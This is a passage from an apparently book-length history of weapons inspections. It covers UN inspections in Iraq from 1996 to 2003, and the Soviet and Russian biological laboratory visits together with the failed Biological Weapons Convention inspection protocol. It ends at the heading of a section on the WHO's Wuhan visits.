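By June 1996 UNSCOM was looking for the organisation that hid prohibited items as well as for the items themselves. Its main suspect was the Special Republican Guard, which, as the Washington Institute pointed out, also protected Saddam Hussein's regime. That month Iraq cited national security in refusing entry to four of six sites, most of them linked to this force or to the regular Republican Guard.

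UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, responded with special rules for "sensitive" sites. Inspectors could surround a site at once, but they had to wait for a senior Iraqi official before entering, and normally only four of them could go in. Ekeus told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the rules allowed some delay without giving up control of the exits, which inspectors also watched from helicopters. He said that every member of the Security Council except the United States and Britain welcomed the rules.

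The two objectors had a valid concern, since four people can look round a small office but cannot reach every filing cabinet in a large headquarters before the staff do. In January 1998 Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, complained that Iraqi personnel were moving through sites ahead of the inspectors, possibly to clear them, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). By then the two sides had agreed to allow larger teams into some sites, and the waits had become shorter.

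Butler eventually abandoned the 1996 rules as unworkable. In December 1998, inspectors went to a Ba'ath Party headquarters, acting on what Butler called solid evidence of banned material. Iraq still tried to apply the rules. It demanded a formal letter stating what the team was looking for, and the team never got satisfactory access.

### Diplomats in the palaces

Iraq had completely barred inspectors from eight "presidential sites", large compounds with offices, warehouses and guest houses as well as residences. Diamond and Leklem reported in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated the opening of the sites in February 1998, when an American-led attack was possibly only days away. Under the agreement, senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors.

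Twenty diplomats and about 70 inspectors toured the sites between 26 March and 2 April. Duelfer, who led the inspectors, gives his account in the report sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Most buildings were empty, and the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared the sites because it expected to be bombed, a reasonable expectation that spring.

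The visits were meant to map the compounds for later surprise inspections rather than search them. Inspectors looked briefly into about 1,000 buildings in eight days, or roughly 40 a day for each of the three entry teams. They found nothing illegal, but this was very weak evidence of compliance because Iraq had a month's notice.

Most of the diplomats only watched, though a few took Iraq's side in arguments with the inspectors. The bigger problem was that Iraq wanted a diplomat present in every building the inspectors entered. The agreed procedures did not require this, and Duelfer warned that it would make surprise much harder, because UNSCOM might have to fly in several diplomats before each visit. Iraq also thought the agreement covered visits for only a limited period, while UNSCOM wanted permanent access. The two sides left that dispute for later.

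### Minders and leaked plans

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate sent minders on every visit. They filmed the inspectors' tours, meetings and interviews, and Tucker thought the filming alone discouraged workers from speaking freely. Some minders stopped workers from answering questions or made English speakers use an interpreter. During the palace visits, five or more Iraqis often accompanied each inspector inside a building, and the inspectors sometimes had to ask them to wait outside so the inspection team could work.

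Some escorts helped the inspectors. The ministers who came to the palaces could settle arguments on the spot. When nobody had a key, Iraqi staff were often ready to break down the door, even if it was steel.

In July 1996 Iraq said it would choose which weapons scientists UNSCOM could interview and set the rules for the interviews. Ekeus withdrew the team. Interviews still had some value when minders were present, because interviewees contradicted one another and the official declarations. In an article for UNIDIR, Graham Pearson reported that several witnesses had been persuaded to change their recollections.

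There is good evidence that Iraq learned of some inspections in advance. Its agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to their radio traffic. Iraq learned more from long helicopter flights, because it insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences. Inspectors named a large block of airspace to disguise their destination, but Iraq could still tell whether the block contained one of its secret sites. Iraq had also placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industry, defected to Jordan in August 1995, he met Ekeus and recognised the interpreter as one of his own agents.

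In 1996, Tucker reasonably blamed such leaks for the many raids after 1992 that found nothing, and some sites did look freshly swept. But Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons before those raids, so many of them probably found nothing because there was nothing to find. Inspectors could not tell from an empty building alone which explanation was correct.

### Al Hakam

Iraq did not fight to keep inspectors out of Al Hakam, its largest germ weapons plant. The plant was in the desert about 80 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Iraq said it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, which both require fermenters, as anthrax does. The plant had none of the containment that a Western laboratory would use for dangerous germs, so many inspectors concluded that nobody could have made weapons there. They had not imagined that Iraq would be willing to endanger its workers in this way. Iraq later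 admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at the site.

The inspectors were in the right building but failed to recognise what they saw. The dryer on the pesticide line did look suspicious, though, because it could make particles too fine to settle on crops but small enough for people to breathe deep into their lungs.

Import records provided much stronger evidence. Foreign suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria. UNSCOM could find only 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to four regional clinics to diagnose patients, and that all four had burned down in riots. But all of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing medium would have lasted them at least 85 years. It had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although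 growth medium spoils soon after opening and hospitals normally buy it in packs of a kilogram or less.

Iraq had also named ten scientists in what it called a small defensive programme, but listed nobody between the directors and the technicians. UNSCOM noticed the gap and eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. Inspectors interviewed over 50 Iraqis after a review of the evidence in late 1994, and in February 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq it had concluded that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. On 1 July Iraq admitted having an offensive programme but denied putting germs into weapons, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996).

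Kamel defected five weeks later. Iraq withdrew the declaration it had handed over days before and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It then sent Ekeus to a chicken farm that had belonged to Kamel, where he found boxes holding more than half a million pages on Iraq's weapons programmes. UNSCOM had uncovered the production of biological weapons before anyone defected, mostly by checking paperwork, but Iraq admitted to the bombs and warheads only because of the defection. UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in May and June 1996.

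### The inspectors return

UNSCOM left in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes. Iraq then kept inspectors out for nearly four years. In November 2002, with American troops gathering in the region, the Security Council's Resolution 1441 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA even stronger rights. It ended the special treatment of presidential sites and allowed inspectors to freeze movement in and around a site. They could also interview anyone in private, or take witnesses and their families abroad.

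In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited. By early March the IAEA had made a further 218 inspections at 141 sites. In December a team entered one of the Baghdad palaces after waiting a few minutes, without any diplomats.

UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that his teams had given no notice of any inspection and that Iraq had nearly always let them in promptly. He had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. Nine days earlier, US Secretary of State Colin Powell had told the Council that Iraq was clearing sites before inspectors arrived, and had shown satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot. Blix answered that the trucks could just as easily have been there for routine work.

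Private interviews went much worse. By late January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people to be interviewed alone, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on talking at the Monitoring Directorate's offices. Under pressure, Iraq agreed to encourage its scientists to talk alone. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked had accepted its terms, 7 of them in the previous week.

Washington wanted Blix to interview Iraqi scientists outside the country. He was reluctant because he could not force anyone to go, and a scientist who went would leave relatives behind even if the closest family came too. By March 2003 he had accepted that a witness inside Iraq could hardly be free of pressure. He said he would soon request interviews abroad, but the war began before any took place.

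Iraq probably harmed itself by resisting private interviews. Its scientists' account, that the weapons were gone, was mostly true, but with a minder or a tape recorder in the room nobody could distinguish it from a rehearsed lie. Private interviews would also have revealed some embarrassing details. Kay reported in October 2003 that Iraqi scientists had admitted deliberately withholding information from the UN, according to American Rhetoric's *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*. His team had also found a secret network of laboratories run by the intelligence service, and equipment that Iraq should have declared.

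### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, under Kay and then Duelfer. The table compares its conclusions with the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 and with what the inspectors had reported by March 2003. The summaries of the estimate and of most of the group's findings come from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into the intelligence failure.

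| Programme | American estimate, 2002 | Inspectors, March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Restarted, with a bomb possible by 2010 | No evidence that it had restarted | No attempt to restart it after 1991 |
| Biological | Weapons and mobile factories | None found, but old anthrax unaccounted for | No stockpiles or mobile factories |
| Chemical | Production resumed, with perhaps 500 tonnes in stock | A few empty warheads, but old bombs and nerve agent unaccounted for | A few old munitions and no credible sign of new production |
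| Missiles | Some exceeded the range limit | One type exceeded it, and Iraq was destroying them | Some exceeded the limit |

The inspectors were right, or nearly right, on every point. But Blix and the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had told the Council different things. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme in three months of inspections. He had also rejected two of Washington's main pieces of evidence, concluding that aluminium tubes most American agencies thought were for centrifuges were probably for rockets, and that documents about uranium from Niger were forged.

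Blix was much more guarded, saying that the weapons Iraq could not account for might not exist but that he could not rule them out. In January he had described an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which he said inspectors had to treat as unaccounted for.

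The gaps in the accounts dated from 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons instead of handing them over. Iraq said it had destroyed 29,172 chemical munitions by itself, but UNSCOM could not confirm the destruction of 15,620 of them because of the method Iraq had used. ElBaradei's task was easier because making nuclear weapons requires large plants and uranium leaves traces.

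UNSCOM's record in the 1990s was more mixed. It was right that Iraq was lying about its past, but by 1998 its suspicion that weapons remained was mostly wrong. In their December 1998 reports to the Council, the IAEA said Iraq had cooperated well enough for it to work efficiently and effectively, while Butler said UNSCOM could not do its job, although both teams had been in Iraq in the same month. Annan (1998) forwarded both reports in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*.

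### Why Iraq obstructed

UNSCOM's officials and most Western governments thought Iraq was unlikely to endure sanctions and bombing unless it had something to hide. This was sensible until 1995, because the soldiers at the trucks and in the car park were guarding real evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq hid the boxes from the chicken farm for four years.

After 1995, blocked access repeatedly proved to be a poor sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. In July 1996 inspectors at a roadblock saw long objects leaving a site they could not reach. The Washington Institute judged that the objects were probably Scud missiles, while Iraq said they were concrete pillars. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. Granting access was not a reliable sign of honesty either, because Iraq had let inspectors into Al Hakam while it was still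 lying about the plant.

Iraq said it limited inspectors' access for security reasons, which was partly true. The guards suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so their records would have been useful to anyone trying to kill him. In 1996 Iraq complained that the United States was using UNSCOM to spy on it, and Ekeus called the claim baseless. In January 1999 the United States confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States gave UNSCOM the information it needed and kept the rest. Press reports said the information had helped to choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. Butler denied that his inspectors were spies.

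Saddam also had his reputation to protect. He told the FBI after his capture that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. A CIA review in 2006 faulted the agency's analysts for thinking too little about what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect, including its security and status. The review, quoted by the SASS Institute (2012), concluded that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

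Security and prestige explain only part of Iraq's obstruction. Iraq hid documents and equipment, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Even so, obstruction was weak evidence of a stockpile. Suppose a government like Saddam's would obstruct inspectors nine times in ten if it had weapons and eight times in ten if it had none. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that it had weapons should then raise that estimate only to 53% after seeing it obstruct inspectors.

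### Why the findings did not persuade Washington and London

Inspectors had been wrong about Iraq before. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s without discovering the secret programme next to it. When Kamel defected in the summer of 1995, UNSCOM had essentially decided that Iraq had disarmed except in the biological field. According to a declassified Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* (2011), the admissions that followed embarrassed Ekeus. Four days before the invasion, US Vice-President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Saddam.

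People remembered Kamel's other revelations but not his 1995 statement to UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. That statement became public shortly before the war.

American analysts had also stopped treating clean inspections as evidence. The WMD Commission found that they demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and that some took any contrary information as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The aluminium tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had shown inspectors in 1996, yet analysts called the rockets a cover story. Anyone who thinks Iraq can hide everything must also think inspectors have no chance of finding weapons, so another 700 clean inspections would not change that person's mind.

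The American and British governments also believed that their secret sources knew more than the inspectors. Nearly everything American agencies thought they knew about mobile germ factories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Inspections could test such intelligence. UNMOVIC visited dozens of sites that governments had suggested, and Blix later said that it had found something at only three of them, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. Washington and London mostly continued to distrust the inspections, even though these results were a good reason to doubt the tips.

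Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. The United States already had a large army in the Gulf and did not want to keep it there through the summer. It had also made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, a goal that no inspection report could have met. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the bombing began two days later.

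## Visits to Soviet and Russian biological laboratories and the failed inspection protocol

Some of the inspectors who investigated Iraq's germ weapons had already dealt with a much bigger programme in the Soviet Union. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile such weapons, but it has never provided for inspections. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

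Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax broke out downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Western governments got better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did secret weapons research. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account, and in 1990 he agreed to let experts from both countries visit some of Biopreparat's institutes.

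People from both sides later described these visits. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in all of them and in the later ones in Russia, the United States and Britain, gave his account in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). Frank Malinoski, an American army medical researcher on the team, described them in an interview for the television documentary series Frontline (*Frank Malinoski*). Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, escorted the team. He defected to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and explained in his memoir, *Biohazard*, how he had deceived the visitors.

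Alibek's account is not fully reliable. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, based partly on Soviet documents, contradict his claim that the programme had germ warheads for a long-range missile. But his description of the visits mostly agrees with that of the visitors he was trying to deceive.

### Four institutes in January 1991

Alibek learned in October 1990 that the visitors were coming, three months before they arrived. The two sides spent much of that time bargaining over the number of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team and what it could record. In December the American experts flew to London, expecting to go on to Moscow within a day or two. Soviet negotiators kept them there for two weeks, and the Americans went home for the holidays. Kelly thought the long negotiations gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

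Preparations had begun years before. By November 1986, according to the Maryland slides, the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying germ weapons and the machines that filled them, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors into the country. The prospect of inspections thus led to some disarmament, although research on new weapons continued.

Alibek says Biopreparat itself decided which of its roughly 40 facilities to open. He left out plants at Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk, whose industrial fermenters he thought any expert would recognize for what they were. Kelly says the four sites were picked because Pasechnik knew them well. Both accounts may be partly right, since Alibek offered Pasechnik's old institute believing the visitors would insist on it anyway. The military refused to open any of its sites.

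The team of about 15 had two days at each institute, and the hosts set out to waste that time. Alibek told the bus driver not to hurry. At Lyubuchany, near Moscow, the director talked about his research for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, which left only a few hours for the inspection. The institutes had also stocked up on vodka and cognac. By the time the visitors reached Obolensk, a centre for work on bacteria, they had recognised the tactic and refused the food.

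The director at Obolensk told the team they could see anything they liked, but that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. Alibek had ordered the staff to disinfect the entire facility that weekend, so there was no danger, but the threat worked well because an expert in quarantine would have missed the remaining sites. According to Kelly, the hosts used it to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols, the fine mists that spread germs through the air.

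Christopher Davis, who led the British group, had a map and asked to see a building with a new chamber for explosive tests. The guide could not find the key to one of its rooms, and when he opened the door he said the light bulb had gone. Davis took out a torch. The guide tried to grab it, and the two men struggled until someone sent them back to the conference room, where Alibek conceded that the rules did not forbid torches. Using the torch, Davis saw dents in the walls like those left by flying fragments. The guide said that builders had made them with hammers while fitting the door. This annoyed Alibek, who had given everyone a better answer, that the explosions were part of defence research.

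In Siberia the team visited Vector, the main centre for work on viruses. Alibek kept the visitors on the ground floor of one of its main laboratories, below the floors for smallpox, Ebola and other deadly viruses. When they asked to take air samples and swabs, he offered to request permission but warned that they would have to wait, and they dropped the matter. He had feared for months that they would bring equipment that could detect smallpox DNA. The visitors learned of the smallpox work anyway when technical staff admitted it, though senior officials then contradicted the staff. An international agreement allowed only laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow to hold the virus.

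At the last stop, in Leningrad, one of the visitors asked about a large milling machine that could grind dried germs into a powder fine enough to inhale, and the deputy director said it was for salt. The machine had been too heavy to remove.

### What the experts could infer

The visitors saw a lot of empty space. Malinoski remembered an empty cold room, two storeys high and about 40 feet square, and nobody would say what it had been for. The visitors met between ten and thirty people at institutes that employed thousands. The hosts talked more in the corridors than in tape-recorded meetings, and the director at Obolensk boasted that Americans did not know how virulent plague could be.

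Interviews with ordinary employees might have helped less than expected. According to the Maryland slides, the cover story had two layers, with outsiders and some staff told that an institute did civilian work and others told that it did secret research on defence. Only 30 of Vector's 4,200 employees had clearance to know about the weapons. Inspectors who interviewed 30 employees at random would have had about a 19% chance of meeting at least one of them, and many of the others could have repeated the cover story in good faith. Many must have guessed the truth, however. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

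The team correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had an active weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the treaty. But when Malinoski was asked what had shown that the hosts were lying, he first cited the earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's information, and then the size of the programme. Obolensk had three floors for plague in a single building, while the American army needed only two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland for all its work on defence.

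The visits therefore mostly confirmed what the experts already believed. Without a defector's account, a team might have accepted the empty rooms and large fermenters as Soviet inefficiency, much as early inspectors accepted Iraq's plant at Al Hakam as a feed factory. The smallpox was better evidence because the team had not expected it and the agreement on the virus ruled out an innocent explanation. It still proved only a breach of that agreement. Kelly conceded that the visits had produced no "smoking gun", and Biopreparat told the Soviet leadership that the foreigners were suspicious but could prove nothing.

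### The Soviet visit to the United States

Gorbachev's invitation had come without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials wanted visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team of 13, including Alibek, toured four American sites. Fort Detrick, the Dugway test range in Utah and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas had belonged to the American germ weapons programme, which President Richard Nixon ended in 1969. The fourth site was a vaccine maker in Pennsylvania.

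The Americans rehearsed too. At Fort Detrick the deputy commander held a role-playing exercise in which some of the managers pretended to be sceptical Soviet visitors. When the real ones came, he gave them a map and let them choose the buildings. They asked for a round one that Soviet intelligence had identified from satellite pictures as a possible test chamber. It contained a heap of grey powder, and the Americans said this was salt for the roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and found that it was. (The Leningrad institute had given nearly the same answer about its mill, without offering anything to taste.)

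During the Soviet team's visits to American sites, one member climbed onto a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles. Another stopped the bus at Pine Bluff to climb a water tower. Alibek paid more attention to the rust, peeling paint and dusty floor of the old waste-treatment building, where he picked up a notebook with entries from 1973. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand on the Soviet side. Alibek and Lev Sandakchiev, the director of Vector, decided that the Americans were no longer making germ weapons.

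The military members disagreed. They had seen old storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and Soviet officials argued that the United States had only mothballed its programme. This was a possible interpretation of the equipment. But before the trip, Alibek's superior, Yuri Kalinin, had told one of the team to bring back evidence of weapons whatever he saw. According to Alibek, Kalinin and that colleague then attached a summary to the team's ten-page report claiming that the visit proved the American programme still existed. The report went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the military that Russia continue its own research. Alibek resigned soon afterwards.

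The American decision to show old weapons sites freely convinced the visitors best able to judge them, but it did not determine what the visitors' government was told, because Kalinin needed an American threat to keep Biopreparat running.

### The promise of September 1992

In April 1992 Yeltsin banned work on germ weapons by decree. New information from another defector suggested that the work was continuing, and Britain and the United States pressed Russia again. The three governments met in Moscow in September and issued a joint statement, which appears in full in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992).

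Russia agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time". Visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make audio and video recordings, as long as they respected trade secrets. Comparable visits to American and British facilities would follow the first visits in Russia.

On paper, this was better access than the team had in 1991 in almost every way, with the important exception of military laboratories. The statement listed the same rights for them only as a subject for working groups to discuss. Russia had therefore promised in 1992 only to negotiate about its military sites, although some later accounts say that it promised to open them.

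Access to civilian sites also shrank. In May 1993 the three governments completed an agreement on trade secrets that limited sampling and recording and introduced managed access. The host had to provide a briefing and staff authorised to discuss past work, though this did not guarantee that they would discuss it truthfully. The official notice period was 24 hours, but visitors often named a site on a Friday and arrived on the Monday.

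### The visits from 1992 to 1994

| Date | Place | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, St Petersburg (Pasechnik's old institute) | Americans and British, as observers of a Russian inquiry |
| October 1993 | Veterinary virology institute, Pokrov; chemical plant, Berdsk | Americans and British |
| January 1994 | Chemical plant, Omutninsk; Institute of Microbiology, Obolensk | Americans and British |
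| February to early March 1994 | Two Pfizer sites, at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island animal disease centre, New York | Russians |
| March 1994 | Evans Medical, Liverpool | Russians |

The British government gave parliament two different totals for the visits to Russia. In Hansard (1994), the official record of debates, a minister counted five sites since September 1992, the first visited in November of that year. A later answer, also in Hansard, gave four. The later answer seems to leave out the St Petersburg inquiry, a Russian investigation that foreign observers were invited to watch, although they ended up asking the questions while the Russian officials looked on. The answers also differ on whether the 1993 visits took place in September or October, but Kelly's account supports October.

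The later answer withheld the names of all the sites on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Kelly published them in 2002, but the teams' reports stayed classified, so the public had to rely on brief official summaries. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) quotes one such summary, the American finding that much of the infrastructure had no commercial purpose and kept its links to the Russian military.

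Kelly adds that at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors saw hardened buildings for large-scale production, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. These features are much harder to remove than flasks or files, and the hosts could not hide them with a weekend's notice or a rehearsed briefing. They showed what the plants had been built to do, but not whether anyone still planned to use them.

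The visitors could name four sites in each round. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that also looked suspicious, but Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site. It would let the visitors go to a neighbouring organisation only if they gave up one of their other choices.

On the Western side, mainly private companies had to deal with the short notice. Pfizer had 48 hours' warning at each of its sites and was so worried about its secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. The old plant at Vigo had been built for anthrax in the Second World War and was plainly derelict. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have exposed any of Pfizer's secrets, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

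Evans Medical in Liverpool had a much easier time than Pfizer. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry helped the company handle requests for access, and it satisfied Kelly, at least, that it had never done anything illegal. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that expert help could have prevented some of the trouble at Pfizer.

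### How reciprocity ended the visits

Britain had opposed reciprocity from the start. The argument for it was that Soviet laboratory directors might never have admitted foreigners without some visits in return, and Kelly accepted that it kept the process going. But the two sides did not have equal numbers of suspicious sites. At four sites a round, seeing all 40 or so of Biopreparat's facilities would have taken ten rounds, and on a strict count Russia could have claimed 40 visits in exchange, each an opportunity to accuse the West of something. Malinoski considered the demand for reciprocal visits a stalling tactic. He would have expected Soviet officials to try to recruit someone on the team if they had really believed in an American weapons programme, and he pointed out that none had.

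In 1994 the talks turned to military laboratories. Russia first wanted agreement on "rules of the road", including a two-day limit on visits, a narrow definition of a site and objectives that both sides had approved beforehand. It also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries. David Franz, an American colonel at the talks in Moscow that year, recalled in an interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the two sides haggled over the number of laboratories and inspectors and what each side could cover up. He had come to think the Americans should have sent more scientists and tried to solve a common problem instead of trying to force the Russians to confess.

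Franz may be right that more scientists would have improved the atmosphere, but they seem less likely to have opened the military sites. Russian scientists did not control those sites, and according to the Maryland slides, the Defence Ministry repeatedly overturned what Russian diplomats had agreed.

At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to visits to military laboratories that August. Leitenberg noted that they had still not taken place a year later. The Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 but got no reply, and the process ended. By then the American and British governments wanted other things from Yeltsin, and neither wanted to weaken him.

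The visitors never entered the military institutes at the centre of the programme, so they had no chance of detecting weapons work there. Nothing they saw at Berdsk or Obolensk could provide reassurance about those institutes. Kelly wrote in 2002 that the military part of the programme was still hidden.

### The draft inspection protocol

While these visits were failing, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention were negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. The talks ran in Geneva from January 1995 to August 2001. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) describes this text in detail.

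Members would have had to declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants each year. A new organisation, modelled on the one for chemical weapons, would have checked the declarations. It could have sent people to a site in several ways:

| Type | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random visit | Check that a declared site matches its declaration | At most 120 a year worldwide and 7 in any one country; about two weeks' notice; two days on site |
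| Clarification | Settle a question about a declaration | Consultation came first |
| Assistance visit | Help a member that asked for it | By invitation |
| Field investigation | Examine a suspicious outbreak or alleged attack | Negotiators never settled all the rules on timing, access and who could stop it |
| Facility investigation | Examine a site suspected of breaking the treaty | The same |

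Random visits were unlikely to expose a secret weapons plant. Suppose a country declared 40 facilities and was making weapons at one of them. Seven random visits a year would give a 17.5% chance of reaching that facility within the year, and its staff would then have two weeks to sterilise the equipment. If the country had not declared the plant, the chance would be zero. The visits were better at making false declarations hard to maintain, since the host would have to keep a plant's records, equipment and staff consistent with a cover story every year. To pursue a serious suspicion, members would have needed a facility investigation.

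The hosts would also have had managed access, with much the same duties as in a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. The biological draft left even more to the host's judgement. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016), it would have let a government take whatever measures it thought necessary to protect confidential information, and required inspectors to respect them.

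Several governments tried visits of this kind during the 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain and Brazil later held a joint practice visit. The organisers generally reported that a company could show what it was doing without losing commercial secrets. The trials are reasonable evidence about whether companies can protect those secrets, but they provide hardly any about whether inspectors would detect a weapons programme, because nobody at the plants was hiding one.

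### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the compromise text and said that no redrafting could make it acceptable. It argued mainly that biological weapons differ from chemical ones because a biological weapons facility can be small, temporary and indistinguishable from an ordinary laboratory, so inspections would be unlikely to find it. The United States alone might have tens of thousands of relevant facilities. Inspecting a useful share of them would require an organisation far larger than the chemical weapons inspectorate, and no government at the talks was willing to pay for one.

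Much of this was true. Supporters usually replied that the protocol would be worth having even if it did not expose every secret laboratory. The previous administration, under Bill Clinton, had seen it as a way to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and had never claimed it could verify the treaty. The European Union and Australia thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Other countries shared some of the US objections but wanted to keep negotiating.

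Washington also objected that visits would cost biotechnology companies money and might expose their secrets, and that a malicious accusation could force a firm to reveal confidential information to clear its name. American drug companies had pressed for strong managed access throughout the talks, and the earlier Russian visit to Pfizer made them press harder. The limits they won made visits less likely to find anything, which then became an argument against having visits at all. The companies should not be blamed for the outcome, however, because the government decided how much weight to give them and had handled the Pfizer visit badly.

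Some industry experts thought that weak visits were the worst choice even for business. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, ran exercises with specialists and concluded in its report that the short, restricted visits in the draft protocol would often produce ambiguous results. An ambiguous report might hurt a company more than a thorough inspection that cleared it. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS with experts from the drug industry, set out plans for monitoring and disputed the common view that monitoring could not work without exposing trade secrets.

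The American objection about defence research is the hardest to answer, and the United States saw no solution to the problem. If governments had to declare everything they did to protect their soldiers from germs, they would reveal their weaknesses, but if they could leave things out, a cheat could hide a weapons programme among the undeclared work.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had built a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet and a mock germ factory, and planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified. According to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), the United States had not reported this work in its yearly declarations to the United Nations. The Pentagon said that the work was defensive and legal, and it may well have been. But Alibek had prepared the same explanation for the explosions at Obolensk,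 where it was false. Because the legality of much of this research under the treaty depends on its purpose, inspectors would have faced the dual-use problem in both countries.

Even without the American rejection, agreement on the protocol was far from certain. China, Iran, Cuba, Libya and Pakistan had resisted Tóth's text earlier in the year, and some of them became enthusiastic about the talks only after the United States had ended them. Russia also had demands over definitions and thresholds.

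### The talks since 2001

The US government still opposed the inspection protocol after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. It proposed instead that the United Nations investigate suspicious outbreaks without inspecting facilities, and that the country under investigation keep control of the area. Zanders and colleagues pointed to the 1979 outbreak at Sverdlovsk as a reason to include facilities, since the anthrax had escaped from one. On the last day of a review conference in December, the United States asked the other members to end the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting broke up in anger.

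When the conference resumed in November 2002, the members settled for yearly meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security. They did not return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group to discuss it and several other topics, preferably finishing its work by the end of 2025. The group missed that date and had not agreed on a system of inspections. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work.

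As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectors. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack, but a member that suspects a laboratory can only raise the matter with the other government or complain to the Security Council. Kelly expected Russia to veto any Council inquiry into its own programme.

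## The World Health Organization's visits to Wuhan and to the smallpox laboratories

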